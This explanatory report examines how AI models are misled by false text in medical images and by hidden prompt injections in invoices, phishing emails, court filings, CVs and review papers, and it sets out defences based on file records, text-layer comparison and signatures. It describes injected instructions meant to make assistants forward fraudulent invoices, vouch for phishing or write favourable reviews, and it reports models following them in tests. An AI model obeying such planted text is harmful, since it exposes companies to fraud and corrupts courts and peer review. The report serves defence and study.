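The term *b*(1 − *a*) is the chance that the label is right and the model's reading of the picture is wrong, and *a*(1 − *b*) is the chance of the reverse. When the two disagree, the label is more likely to be right whenever *b* is larger than *a*. If a model reads skin photographs with 60% accuracy and the label is right 95% of the time, the label is right in 93% of disagreements. If the model's accuracy were 99%, the label would be right in only 16% of disagreements, and the model should rely on the picture.

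A model learns this calculation in training, which adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its predictions more accurate. If words in the image predict the answer better than the tissue does, the adjustments favour the words. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Clusmann and colleagues compare it to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it. Before vision-language models, image classifiers had already learned to rely on the hospital a scan came from, or on markings on the skin, as Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) recount in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*.

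But *b* is an average over ordinary images. Like the low error rate of the knee X-ray markers, it is no guide to an image that an attacker has chosen, because the model's training may not have prepared it for such an image.

A second explanation, offered by Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, is that these models train largely on text-only tasks. They asked models whether chest X-rays were normal and supplied a written report with each image. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time, but 18% of the time when they swapped in a report from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. When they instead swapped the X-ray and kept the report, so that the correct answer was still the one in the report, it was right 82% of the time.

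Those numbers are close to what a model would get if it ignored the picture. GPT-5 scored 83% from the report alone, so 17% of its answers were wrong about the report's own patient. When the report says the opposite of what the X-ray shows, only those wrong answers would match the X-ray, so we would expect a model that read only the report to score 17%. GPT-5 scored 18%. It scored 67% from the X-ray alone, so it had visual evidence that it barely used.

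Neither explanation is proven for the commercial models. None of these experiments examined the data that the companies trained them on.

A model must also be able to read a label to follow it. *MediConfusion* (2024), a set of deliberately confusing medical images, happened to include one with the correct answer written on it. The commercial models and two general open models consistently got it right. The specialist medical models, which had not learned to read text in images, did not. This was a single image, but it suggests that the ability to read, which lets a model use a side marker or scale bar, also exposes it to false ones.

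### Arrows, measuring marks and exam questions

Marks without words can give away part of an answer. An arrow shows where to look, and the measuring crosses on an ultrasound scan show that somebody found something worth measuring. When they do, a test of medical image reading partly measures whether the model noticed the marks.

*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked six collections of medical exam questions for clues of this kind. In 13,940 images, the screening found 5,645 instances of leftover text and 4,970 arrows, boxes or other added marks. Text that revealed the answer or nearly did was much rarer, with 65 high-risk cases.

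Wang and colleagues tested whether models depended on the marks by editing them out of 200 images and asking the same questions again. The effect was small. Some models lost almost nothing, and among the larger losses were 3.75 percentage points for a version of Qwen3.5 and 3.55 for GPT-5.4-mini. Even these losses don't prove that the models used the marks as a shortcut, since an arrow may be part of the question ("what is the structure at the arrow?"), and removing it from a crowded image can make the structure harder to find. The written questions helped models guess the answers far more than the marks did. Thirteen model set-ups averaged 63% with the full input and 54% with the image withheld.

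*MC-CXR* helps explain why arrows matter less than words. In the main experiment, ten models picked one of twelve findings for each chest X-ray. Lee and colleagues counted only cases that a model had got right from the plain image, then added misleading material and recorded which wrong findings the model chose.

| Added to the X-ray | Correct answers that changed | Of those, changed to the finding it suggested |
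|---|---|---|
| An arrow in the wrong place | 61.7% | 16.5% |
| A false preliminary note, typed beside the image | 78.1% | 85.3% |

The arrow often changed the model's answer but rarely determined what the new answer was. Even an arrow that pointed at the real abnormality changed 42.4% of the correct answers. With a note, the model usually switched to the answer written in the note. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this difference is partly because a note, unlike an arrow, can name a disease. The models were also bad at the basic task. They got 8–36% correct from the image alone, and random choice would get about 8%, so some of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which change easily.

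### Would a better reader resist?

The most hopeful interpretation is that models follow labels because their vision is poor, and that the problem will shrink as it improves. The calculation above supports this, as do Gemini 2.5 Pro's results. It was the most accurate of the four models on the surgical clips, and false text reduced its accuracy the least. It also sometimes warned that the overlay did not match the video.

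Models have become better at interpreting medical images, though unevenly. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* compares successive models on that exam. Gemini 3 Pro improved on its predecessor's ability to interpret images, the Claude models did modestly better when shown the images, and GPT-5.1 showed no significant gain.

Medical training may also help. The models in the pathology study had no special training on tissue slides, and models with such training are likely to make the error less often, according to heise online's *AI in medicine*. But the evidence from chest X-rays is discouraging. Google's MedGemma, which is adapted to medicine, fell from 76% to 28% when Restrepo and colleagues gave it a report that contradicted the X-ray. In *MC-CXR*, false notes reduced accuracy more on average for the two medical models than for the general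 ones. Both experiments put the text beside the image, so they do not show how a specialist model would treat ink on a slide.

It is also unclear how much of this behaviour is a mistake. Lee and colleagues note that radiologists are expected to read the patient's history and earlier reports along with the image. A pathologist normally learns a tumour's mutations from a laboratory test, so for the thyroid slides a written result is better evidence than the tissue's appearance. A doctor who had only the slide and the false label might well have repeated the label. Nobody knows how often doctors would do this, because the pathology, skin and surgical studies didn't give them the same false labels. The behaviour is most clearly a mistake when a careful person would see that the image contradicts the label, as with visible blood, or when the clue is weak, such as a hospital logo.

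The labels were artificial too. The researchers added the pen marks by computer and placed them on the emptiest part of the slide, where they were easy to read. Real marks can be smudged, abbreviated or half off the edge. Hospitals could also change the model's input by storing annotations separately from the image pixels, or by having the model interpret the image before it receives the label.

Published tests of false text inside medical images appear to cover models only up to spring 2026. A November 2026 study by Gurram and colleagues included later models, such as Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but it did not test text in images. The researchers took 219 images with a visible lesion, such as a polyp, and used software to paint over it with normal-looking tissue. They then asked the models whether the lesion was there. As a control, they painted over an area of the same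 shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact, to check that the models were not just reacting to the editing.

The nine commercial models were right on 83–89% of the original images. After the lesion was erased, they still reported it in 41–62% of cases. They never reported a lesion on a blank grey image, so the question alone did not produce the answer. They reported one on only 9–31% of images that had never shown a lesion.

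Some erasures may have left traces that a model could legitimately notice. Specialists accepted 20 of the 36 erasures they checked, and on those 20 the models still reported the lesion 43% of the time, with a wide margin of error (32–56%). An earlier experiment supports this result. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, replaced chest X-rays with ones showing the opposite finding. Four systems that did use the image still kept about half of their correct answers.

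These experiments are evidence against the idea that late-2026 models read images accurately enough to avoid being misled by a false label, because a model that reports a polyp after someone has painted it out is relying on something other than the polyp. The experiments can't show how a late-2026 model would respond to a false label.

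## What has happened with invoices, papers, forms and other documents?

People have hidden instructions for AI systems in invoices, phishing emails, court filings, CVs and scientific papers. The attempts are well documented, but there is little evidence that they succeeded outside researchers' tests. The clearest case of lost money followed an ordinary, visible request to change a bank account.

### Emails written for two readers

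On 22 October 2026 Sublime Security, an email security company, saw an invoice fraud aimed at both people and software. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails whose senders posed as a founder or chief executive of the target company. They attached an invoice for about $88,000 from a North American cybersecurity firm, which they also impersonated. They invented an earlier exchange of messages and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. Most recipients were financial controllers.

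A controller who opened the email saw only this, but software reading the underlying text also received an instruction to forward the email, with the invoice unchanged, to what looked like the company's own accounts payable address. If the agent had followed the instruction, the accounts staff would have received the invoice from their own controller's mailbox and could easily have assumed that the controller had accepted it, so the attacker didn't need the agent to pay anything.

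Sublime tried the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some recognised the attack and advised the user to report it. Trent doesn't report that any agent forwarded the email or that any company paid, so it is unknown whether the attack succeeded. Agents can be made to act in this way, at least in demonstrations. Search Engine Journal reports that researchers used calendar invitations in 2025 to make Google's Gemini open windows and turn on a boiler in a real apartment. Google added defences before the researchers published their work.

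The invoice campaign was unusual for Sublime Security, whose own report on it appeared on 26 October. The company's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* separates attacks that try to make an agent act from those that try to make a security filter approve a malicious email. In June, Scholten and Filar (2026) had written in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that attacks on filters made up almost all the prompt injections the company was seeing in use.

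Barracuda, another security company, described a similar phishing email on 7 October, aimed at both the recipient and their AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the email looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message. Opening the attachment would have led to stolen login details or malicious software. If the recipient overlooked the email, hidden text could make their AI assistant present it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

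In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained a hidden instruction to add an urgent task to the assistant's summary, telling the employee to change a supplier's payment details. The attack succeeds if the assistant follows the instruction and the employee then believes the false claim. The employee might distrust a stranger's email about a new bank account but trust the same claim in their own assistant's summary.

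### Invoices with nothing to hide

These frauds still rely mostly on visible lies. In August 2026, attackers sent more than a million emails in a campaign that Microsoft (2026) analysed. They impersonated chief executives and asked accounts departments for payments of nearly $50,000. Each email included a forged invoice and conversation with the software company ServiceNow. About 88% of the targets were American, according to *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026).

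Treating such an email as data does not show that its claims are false, and looking for hidden text doesn't help if there is none. Keepnet, a security training company, examined a fraudulent invoice whose file contained no active code or hidden content. Some fraudsters carelessly leave evidence in the file. Sublime Security's *Fake W-9 leaves evidence of multiple financial fraud attacks* describes a forged US tax form whose file still held the revision history of earlier scams.

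### Court filings and CVs

On 24 July 2026, a man representing himself in a lawsuit against a weight-loss surgery company in Connecticut filed a motion containing tiny white text on a white background. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the court's finding that the text directed any AI system reading the motion to favour the plaintiff. The text also directed the system to treat a clerk's earlier ruling against him as a mistake.

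The court caught this without any detection software. A court employee noticed that two filings had more white space than the plaintiff's others, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. The judge warned the plaintiff about concealed text and called a hearing, but on the morning of the hearing the plaintiff filed more hidden text, this time jokes. Two days later the judge banned him from filing electronically and let the lawsuit continue on paper.

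The hidden text did not affect any ruling, because the court does not use AI to review filings. 404 Media reporters uploaded the motion to ChatGPT, asked it to decide the case, and received a ruling against the plaintiff. When they asked about prompt injection, they received a reply that ChatGPT had noticed and ignored the text, and that the text raised a concern about credibility. This was one informal test, and the model gave that explanation only after a leading question.

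The plaintiff said he had been auditing the court to find out whether it used AI. The judge did not believe him, reasoning that anyone who wanted to address the court's possible use of AI could have done so in visible text, and that hiding the instruction was itself evidence of a malicious purpose. He also compared the hidden instruction to a secret message to a juror, since the other side could not see it or reply.

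The plaintiff's better point about the penalty was that a clerk may scan a paper filing, and faint grey text could survive the scan. Filing on paper removes a text layer that differs from the page, but someone can still print words that a machine reads more easily than a person does.

The judge cited a Brazilian case, which he had translated with Gemini. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) explains that two lawyers in that case had used white text to tell a court's AI tools not to challenge their petition. The court found the text and fined the lawyers.

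Invisible text can also get into a file by accident. In *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, an early warning about white text in court filings, Judge Schlegel notes that a search hit on invisible words may be a glitch or an artefact of OCR.

Hidden text is more common in CVs. Mohan Zhang and co-authors studied 196,682 real CVs and classed about 1% as containing hidden prompt injections, according to Search Engine Journal. More than 90% of these injections were blocks of keywords with no instruction. A detector that looks for commands would miss them, and some of the keywords may name skills the applicant really has. The figures don't show whether hidden text got any applicant an interview.

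### Peer review from both sides

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia found hidden requests for AI reviewers to write positive reviews in draft papers by researchers at 14 institutions in eight countries. People reading the page could not see this text, so it was aimed at referees who gave the paper to a chatbot. Search Engine Journal reports that the researcher Zhicheng Lin later identified 18 affected manuscripts.

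Some authors withdrew or replaced their papers. At least one defended the text as a trap for referees who were secretly using AI. Lin rejected this excuse because the instructions always favoured the authors, whereas someone setting a trap could have told an AI not to review the paper.

*LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) quotes an author whose paper was rejected for "scientific misconduct" over a hidden prompt. The author had added the prompt without consulting the co-authors, and the conference had no explicit rule against such prompts at the time.

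*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews* (2025) points out that Lin's analysis did not examine whether the requests worked. Researchers have since found that they can. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review* (Torrielli, 2025) describes a test in which researchers put hidden instructions into 100 real computer science papers and uploaded them to the ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini websites. The models followed the instructions 78% of the time overall. Search Engine Journal reports that, in the journal version, requests for a favourable review succeeded more than 98% of the time on both systems. These results show what could have happened to the 2025 papers if a referee had used a similar model, but they are not evidence that any of those papers got a better review.

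People other than authors also hide text in papers. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of attacker by motive, not all of them malicious. In 2026 the organisers of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, hid instructions in every paper they sent out for review. An AI system that read the file would include particular phrases in its review, and a referee who submitted those phrases after being told not to use AI would be caught.

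*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, whose authors included reviewers who had broken the conference's rules on AI. One copy of the statement gives the number of these reviewers as 398, and another gives 506. The organisers checked suspicious reviews by hand. In their tests, the hidden text used to detect AI-written reviews worked more than 80% of the time, so some of these reviews probably escaped detection.

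The trap also confused honest referees. One referee wrote in a Reddit post about ICML that they had been about to report the first paper for prompt injection, which ICML forbids, when they found similar text in all the others. The referee would have accused that paper's authors of something the organisers had done. *Prompt Injection in Peer Review*, a blog post on the episode, says ICML told the senior referees not to reject papers solely because of the text ICML itself had hidden in them.

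NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, also used hidden prompts in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* quotes Atito, a researcher who found one in the organisers' copy of her paper. She calls the prompts a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, considers them "viable and feasible".

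The organisers' hidden text was acceptable and the authors' was not because only the organisers had the authority to add it. Organisers are responsible for the review process and may check whether referees follow its rules. An author may argue for a paper, but has no right to direct its referee's verdict. Concealment doesn't explain the difference, since both groups hid their text. Origin and integrity don't separate the two cases as expected either, because the authors wrote their requests into their own papers, while the organisers changed files that carried other people's names.

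The content of the hidden text also matters. The organisers' phrases revealed that a referee had used AI without making the review more or less favourable. The authors and the Connecticut plaintiff each used their text to request a better verdict, which is a good reason to doubt that either text was only a test. The Connecticut judge could treat hiding the text as evidence of bad purpose because an honest filer had no need to hide anything. The same inference doesn't apply to a trap for referees, which has to be hidden to work.

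The organisers' hidden text is meant to expose the referee, who is the chatbot's user. To the chatbot, this is injected text, even if the organisers were entitled to place it. A model that reliably ignored hidden instructions would prevent authors from using them to get favourable reviews, but it would also let the cheating referee go undetected.

### The sixth problem

A hidden request can also be harmless in itself. Howard's experiment, in which Claude and Codex solved a sixth algebra problem that was not on the printed page, used two quiz PDFs that looked identical. The first was ordinary. The second added to its text layer the sixth problem, an extra part of question 3 asking an AI solver to name its maker and version, a request involving a cryptographic signature, and a line from the film *The Shining*. Howard also reversed the stored order of two visible questions.

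Each assistant received each file in a fresh session, with a request for a complete worked answer sheet, including the optional challenge. The request did not mention hidden text. Neither assistant produced a sixth answer for the ordinary quiz.

Apart from the sixth problem, both assistants handled the additions to the altered quiz well. Neither repeated the film line, complied with the signature request or visibly revealed its identity. Both answered the visible questions in their printed order and left out an example that was not for marks. Both noted that the sixth problem was missing from the visible quiz, and Claude explained that it had included the problem for completeness.

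Including the sixth answer was defensible, because the user wanted a complete answer sheet and the problem could have been left over from an earlier draft. The assistants also said where the problem came from, so a teacher could delete the answer in seconds. But neither assistant asked whether the user wanted it. They may have judged each hidden request by what it asked for and accepted the one that looked like schoolwork, though this is only a guess because each assistant was run once per file.

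*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) reports a different result, from a test on a home system of AI agents. Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections containing six instructions for AI readers, most of them hidden, including instructions to run a command and email private files. Four of the six reached the models. In all three set-ups, the assistant gave the correct price, listed the instructions as untrusted and followed none of them. This may be because such instructions are out of place on a page about bins, while an algebra problem fits in an algebra quiz, but the systems also differed, so the comparison doesn't prove this.

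The sixth problem did no damage, so a check that blocks only harmful requests would let it through. A hidden sixth item on an invoice with five printed items would look just as ordinary to software and could change the total.

### Directions that a document system should follow

Business documents are full of short instructions, and a system that ignored them all would make expensive mistakes. The table lists some common ones, what each should lead to if it is genuine, and what someone could achieve with a fake.

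| Text on the document | If it is genuine | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| "Void" on an invoice | The company does not pay it | A real debt goes unpaid |
| "Amended" on an invoice | The company uses this version instead of the old one | An inflated total replaces the agreed one |
| "Pay to the new account" | The company changes the supplier's bank details | The money goes to a fraudster |
| "Forward to accounts payable" | The recipient passes the invoice on | A fake invoice reaches the people who make payments |
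| "Do not bend" on an envelope | The post room keeps it flat | Somebody takes unnecessary care |

A fraudster can copy any of these word for word. The fourth is almost the same as the hidden request in the Sublime case, and it would look normal on a real invoice. Like an "APPROVED" stamp, "void" and "amended" are claims that work as commands. A rule that models should never obey text in documents would either fail to cover these labels or make the system pay cancelled bills.

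The post room should follow a "do not bend" label whoever wrote it, because obeying a false one does almost no harm, while ignoring a real one could ruin a photograph. Software that only files a scan of the envelope can ignore the label, because it doesn't apply to anything the software does.

The request to use a new account is the hardest to judge, because suppliers do change banks. Ignoring a genuine request may delay a payment, but the supplier will probably complain and the company can correct the mistake. If the company follows a false request, it can lose the whole sum before anyone notices.

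Wells Fargo's *Business email compromise* describes a client who received such a request, apparently from a known supplier, on a busy day. He tried to check it by calling the telephone number in the email, then changed the account. The next day his team sent $620,000 to the new account. Nobody noticed the fraud until the real supplier called a week later to ask about its payment.

His check failed because the fraudster had supplied the number. An AI agent that confirms an invoice using contact details printed on the same invoice would make the same mistake. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* cites the Australian Cyber Security Centre as saying that small businesses are frequent targets for criminals because they often approve account changes on trust and by email. A company can avoid this mistake by checking the request against contact and payment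 details it already holds.

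## What can the file itself reveal about where text came from?

Some file formats store notes and marks separately from the picture or page, and some also record who added them and when. This record is useful evidence of where text came from, but it is often missing because everyday steps such as taking a screenshot merge the text into the picture. It can also be false, since someone who can edit a file can usually edit the record too.

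### Where a DICOM file keeps text

DICOM, the format hospitals use for scans, gives software several places to put text. The simplest is the picture itself, and the file's header has a field for such text called Burned In Annotation. The name is misleading, because in the current edition of the standard, DICOM (2026), YES means that the image has enough burned-in text to identify the patient and the date. An X-ray with a side marker, a measurement and a forged diagnosis, but no name, should have the value NO. The field is also optional, and its absence doesn't show whether the image contains burned-in text.

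Hospitals don't always fill in this field correctly. *A pediatric wrist trauma X-ray dataset (GRAZPEDWRI-DX) for machine learning* (Nagy, Janisch and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team prepared 20,327 X-rays from a hospital in Graz, Austria, for publication. They found the headers "routinely inaccurate" on this field but give no error rate. Text was visible on 99.74% of the images, mostly the letters L and R, but they masked text for privacy on only 97. The correct value was therefore probably NO for nearly all of the images, even though they had text.

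Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) gave the field another meaning in *MIMIC-CXR*, setting it to YES whenever their software found any text in one of their 377,110 images. This meaning is more useful for finding injected text, but a program reading the field can't determine which meaning applies.

DICOM (2022) defines an overlay plane as an extra layer that stores marks separately from the picture. Each overlay has one bit per pixel, so each point is either marked or blank, and an image can have up to sixteen overlays. Optional fields hold a label, a description and a subtype that can show whether a user or a program made the marks. The overlay has no field for the author's name or the time they were made. Any text in it is stored as an image, so software needs OCR to read it.

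One kind of overlay maps the pixels that came from the scanner's own measurements, such as the fan-shaped area of an ultrasound scan. The map must exclude burned-in annotation. If a file includes this map, a program can use it to find the areas that a person or the machine's software drew on afterwards.

A DICOM presentation state is a separate object that refers to an image and holds display settings, graphics and text. DICOM (2024) stores the text as characters with coordinates, and the viewer draws them over the image. Software can read this text without OCR, and a hospital can give a model the image and the text separately. The standard requires the date and time of creation, but the creator's name is optional.

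A structured report holds findings as organised entries instead of marks on a picture. DICOM requires each report to record the date and time its content was started and a flag showing whether anyone has verified it. A verified report must also give the person accountable for it, their organisation and the time of verification. Ink stamps such as "PAID" have no rule for choosing between versions, but in DICOM the final, verified report with the latest verification time prevails.

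| Where the text is | Record of the author | Record of the time |
|---|---|---|
| In the pixels | None | None for the text itself |
| Overlay plane | Optional: user or software, but no name | None |
| Presentation state | Optional name | Compulsory |
| Structured report | Author optional; verifier compulsory if verified | Compulsory |

A person with editing software can type a false name into any of these fields unless a digital signature protects the file.

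### How text ends up in the pixels

AI tools are a growing source of burned-in text. Weasis' *AI DICOM Viewer*, a guide to a free program for viewing scans, describes how these tools save their results. One option is a presentation state, which a radiologist can switch off. Another is a Secondary Capture, a picture with the labels or coloured areas burned in. Older viewers can display it, but nobody can remove the additions. A second model that reads the picture receives the first model's findings as part of the scan.

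Whether a note is saved in the image's pixels or separately may depend on a setting that its writer never sees. A technical document from Agfa HealthCare (2007), a maker of imaging systems, describes a workstation that saved annotations either in a presentation state or in the pixels, depending on its configuration. The workstation always burned markers into images prepared for display.

Screenshots usually have burned-in text too, according to Clunie, Flanders and colleagues (2023), in *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group*. So do most ultrasound scans, because for many years hospitals captured the machine's video output instead of its digital data. Scanning an old X-ray film also copies its labels and handwriting along with the anatomy, and *Medical Image De-Identification Resources* (2025) lists digitised film among the more likely places to find burned-in names.

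DICOM has a field that records whether an image is original or derived from another, and whether it came directly from the examination or was made later. This can help a program recognise a screenshot, but DICOM's general rules for images make the field optional.

Exporting a scan to an ordinary image format can burn its marks into the pixels, as Albera and colleagues' viewer can do, or lose them. When Nagy and colleagues converted their X-rays to PNG files, they permanently discarded any overlays. If an overlay had contained a needed measurement, it would have been wrongly discarded before any model saw the image.

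### The parts of a PDF

Clunie and colleagues describe some eye-examination devices that produce their results as PDF pages, which hospitals then store inside DICOM files. PDFs separate text differently from DICOM files.

A PDF's page content is a list of drawing instructions, such as where to place a photograph or a string of characters. The file may name an author and a date for the whole document, but it normally doesn't record either for individual lines. If a fraudster edits the account number on an invoice and saves the file, the new digits become page content like everything around them.

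Comments, highlights and many electronic stamps are annotation objects. The file stores each one separately, with its position and often a name and a date. The name usually comes from the settings of the program that made the annotation, so a user can change it. Many programs can "flatten" a PDF, which merges the annotations into the page content and loses the separate records. Printing and scanning the document has the same effect.

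The text layer is the characters that a program can extract from the page. In a PDF exported from a word processor, these are normally the characters a reader sees. In a scanned document, the page is an image, and OCR software has often added invisible characters so that people can search and copy the text. Invisible text is therefore normal in scans, and a rule that treated it all as an attack would reject many legitimate documents.

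### Comparing the text layer with the visible page

To find text that is in the file but not visible on the page, a program can compare the two:

1. Draw the page as an image, with its annotations, as a person would see it on a screen.
2. Run OCR on the image and keep the position of each word.
3. Extract the stored characters and their positions, and note which ones come from annotations.
4. Ignore differences in spacing, line breaks and joined letters.
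5. Match each piece of stored text with the OCR text at the same place and measure how similar they are.
6. Enlarge the image wherever the two differ or either has no match, and have a person or a second OCR program look at it.

One simple measure of similarity is

*s* = 1 − *d*/*n*

where *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other and *n* is the length of the longer text. Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0.

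Suppose that the program finds three differences on an invoice.

| Place | Stored text | OCR of the visible page |
|---|---|---|
| Total | £1,480.00 | £1,430.00 |
| Bottom margin | A statement that the finance manager has approved the invoice | Nothing |
| Top corner | Nothing | PAID |

The totals differ in one of nine characters, so *s* is 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. The enlarged image clearly shows an 8, so the OCR program misread it and the stored total is right. The statement in the margin has no counterpart, and the enlarged image shows only blank paper there, so the statement is hidden text. The company should check its own records for the approval mentioned in it. The stamp is a picture, so its absence from the text layer isn't suspicious, but this doesn't establish whether the stamp is true.

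Amounts, dates and account numbers need an exact match. Ignoring every difference with a score above 0.85 would save time and automatically dismiss the misread total, but it would also dismiss a stored account number with one wrong digit out of eight, which scores 0.875. On a scanned invoice, an older OCR program may have produced the stored text, so either version can be wrong, and the only way to tell which is to check the image.

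This comparison should have found the sixth problem in Howard's algebra quiz, because it was in the text layer and not on the printed page. It couldn't have shown why the problem was there. An organisation can keep such text from a model by giving the model only the image of the page, but the model must then read every digit from the picture and may make the same mistake as the OCR program.

The comparison can't catch visible lies, such as a fraudster's printed account number, because they are the same in both versions. It may also miss text in the pixels that is too faint for a person to notice, like the hidden text in Akbasli and colleagues' brain scans, because an OCR program may not pick it up either.

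### Checking a label against other records

To find a label that is visible but false, a program needs something to compare it with. It can check a side marker against the file's header. For a knee X-ray, the DICOM field Image Laterality should match the letter in the picture. For a chest X-ray, the program also needs to check the marker's position against the field Patient Orientation, which gives the direction in which the rows of pixels run. If the field's first letter is L, the rows run towards the patient's left, so an R marker should be near the left edge of the picture. An R near the right edge means that the marker or the header is wrong, or that someone flipped the image without updating the header.

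When a file's header and its image disagree, the header may be wrong. Johnson and colleagues show a chest X-ray whose header gives the wrong orientation. A mismatch is still worth investigating, because a surgeon needs to know the correct side whether the cause was an attack or a mistake.

Agreement between the two records is stronger evidence when they were made separately. If a radiographer selects "left" on a screen, and the software uses that choice to fill in the header and draw the letter, one wrong click puts the same mistake in both places. A lead letter that the radiographer puts beside the patient is better evidence because placing it is a separate step.

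Software can check a name in the same way. *Deep classification algorithm for De-identification of DICOM medical images* (2025) describes a program that reads the text in a scan and compares it with details from the header. It is meant to delete names, but a hospital could use the same comparison to find a scan with another patient's name on it. The hospital should also check the doctor's order for the scan, because if staff choose the wrong patient on the machine, the header and the picture may both show the same wrong name. The order may show that this patient was never due for a scan.

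The position and lettering of a machine's own text can also be checked. Clunie and colleagues describe templates that list where each make and model of scanner writes patient details, for each image size. Privacy software uses them to decide which areas to black out. The same templates could reveal a status line where the machine never writes, or in a typeface it doesn't use. They need regular updates because manufacturers change their layouts. The *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* warns that rules based on fixed positions may miss text from other makes and models. An out-of-date template would also wrongly flag genuine text.

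An attacker who has one genuine scan from the same machine can copy its layout and typeface, and can often edit the header to match. In one version of Güler and colleagues' skin experiment, the false diagnosis was in both the picture and the data stored with the file, so a program comparing the two would have found no mismatch. These checks best catch honest mistakes and careless forgeries. A record the attacker could not reach, such as the hospital's own list of orders, is much stronger evidence than another part of the same file.

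### Removing names without removing labels

Hospitals have to remove patients' names from scans before sharing them for research, and they can easily remove useful labels too. Clunie and colleagues warn that general OCR tools may delete labels for body side, orientation and clinical measurements. The DICOM standard includes a note that removing all overlays and text annotations may be more practical than picking out the identifying ones. DICOM doesn't specify how to find names burned into the image, so each hospital or research team has to choose its own method.

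Researchers who publish X-ray collections have differed a lot in how much text they leave in the images. For *PediCXR*, a collection of children's chest X-rays, researchers removed all text by hand. Nagy and colleagues kept the side markers but masked the radiographers' initials. This protected the staff but removed evidence of who had placed each marker.

The program in *Deep classification algorithm for De-identification of DICOM medical images* deletes text from an image if it is more than 49% similar to a sensitive detail in the file's header. The low threshold helps it catch names that the OCR program has misread, but short labels can match by accident. A common measure of similarity is twice the number of letters that two words share in the same order, divided by their total number of letters. "LEFT" and the surname "LEE" score 4/7, or 57%, so a program using this measure could delete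 the side label from Ms Lee's X-ray.

The best numbers on this conflict come from a 2024 competition in which ten teams tried to remove invented patient details from 29,660 DICOM files (Pei, Sutton and colleagues, 2025, *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge*). Under the answer key, they had to hide burned-in details 15 times and leave the pixels unchanged 29,471 times.

| Teams | Errors in hiding details (out of 15) | Errors in leaving pixels unchanged (out of 29,471) |
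|---|---|---|
| One team | 0 | 0 |
| Three teams | 0 | 32, 34 and 69 |
| Three teams | 1, 1 and 3 | 0 |
| Three teams | 8, 11 and 12 | 864, 7 and 259 |

Six of the ten teams made only one kind of error, as one would expect if removing more text protects more names but damages more images. The team in the first row avoided both kinds, while the team in the last row did badly on both. With only 15 details to hide, the results can't reliably show which method is best, as Pei and colleagues also warn.

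The problem barely showed in the overall scores, which ranged from 97.91% to 99.93%, because the 15 burned-in details were a tiny part of more than 580,000 required actions, most of them in the headers. The top-scoring team made errors on 11 of the 15. In one failed case, software misclassified "SEMI-UPRIGHT" as a patient detail and blacked it out. The label gives the patient's position, which a radiologist needs because fluid and air in the chest move when a person sits up.

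A more selective approach classifies the text before deleting it. PureImage, a program for DICOM files, sorts images into those with no text, harmless text or identifying text. On average, it put 94.85% of the images in the right category. But it classifies whole images, so when a name and a side marker appear together, another method has to separate them.

Johnson and colleagues made that separation within each image. Their software looked for dates and patient identifiers, blacked them out and kept text such as the orientation. People then checked 6,900 of the X-rays and found no identifying details. If those images were typical and the checkers missed nothing, probably fewer than about 1 in 2,300 images still show identifying details, which would allow up to around 160 in the whole collection. The researchers did not report how many useful labels the software removed by mistake.

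The image's header lists the position of every black box, so a later user can see that a box covers something removed for privacy and did not come from the scanner. Few of the checks above are possible once the names and most of the header have been removed, so a hospital that wants to compare a scan with its order has to do so first.

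## What can a digital signature prove about text in an image?

A digital signature can show whose key signed a file and whether anyone has changed the file since. This fixes the main weakness of ordinary file records, which is that a forger can usually edit them along with the text. But a signature on an image covers all the pixels together, so it rarely shows who wrote a particular label, and it never shows that the label is true.

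### How signing and checking work

A signer has two mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. Signing and checking a scan takes four steps:

1. The signer's software calculates a fingerprint of the data, also called a hash. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing one pixel gives a completely different result.
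2. The software combines the fingerprint with the private key to make the signature, and stores the signature with the data.
3. The recipient's software calculates the fingerprint again from the data it received, and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches.
4. The recipient's software reads the certificate, a small file that links the public key to a person, organisation or machine. A certificate also has a period of validity and the signature of an authority that has checked the owner's identity, as *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* explains.

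For scans, DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026) specifies a signing method called RSA, which raises numbers to powers and keeps the remainder after a division. In a toy version, everyone knows the number *n* = 33 and the public key *e* = 3, and only the signer knows the private key *d* = 7. If the fingerprint *h* is 4, the signature is

*s* = *h*ᵈ mod *n* = 4⁷ mod 33 = 16

The recipient's software then calculates

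*s*ᵉ mod *n* = 16³ mod 33 = 4

which matches the fingerprint. If a forger has changed the file so that its fingerprint is now 5, the calculation still gives 4 and the check fails. Anyone could work out *d* from numbers this small, but a real *n* has hundreds of digits.

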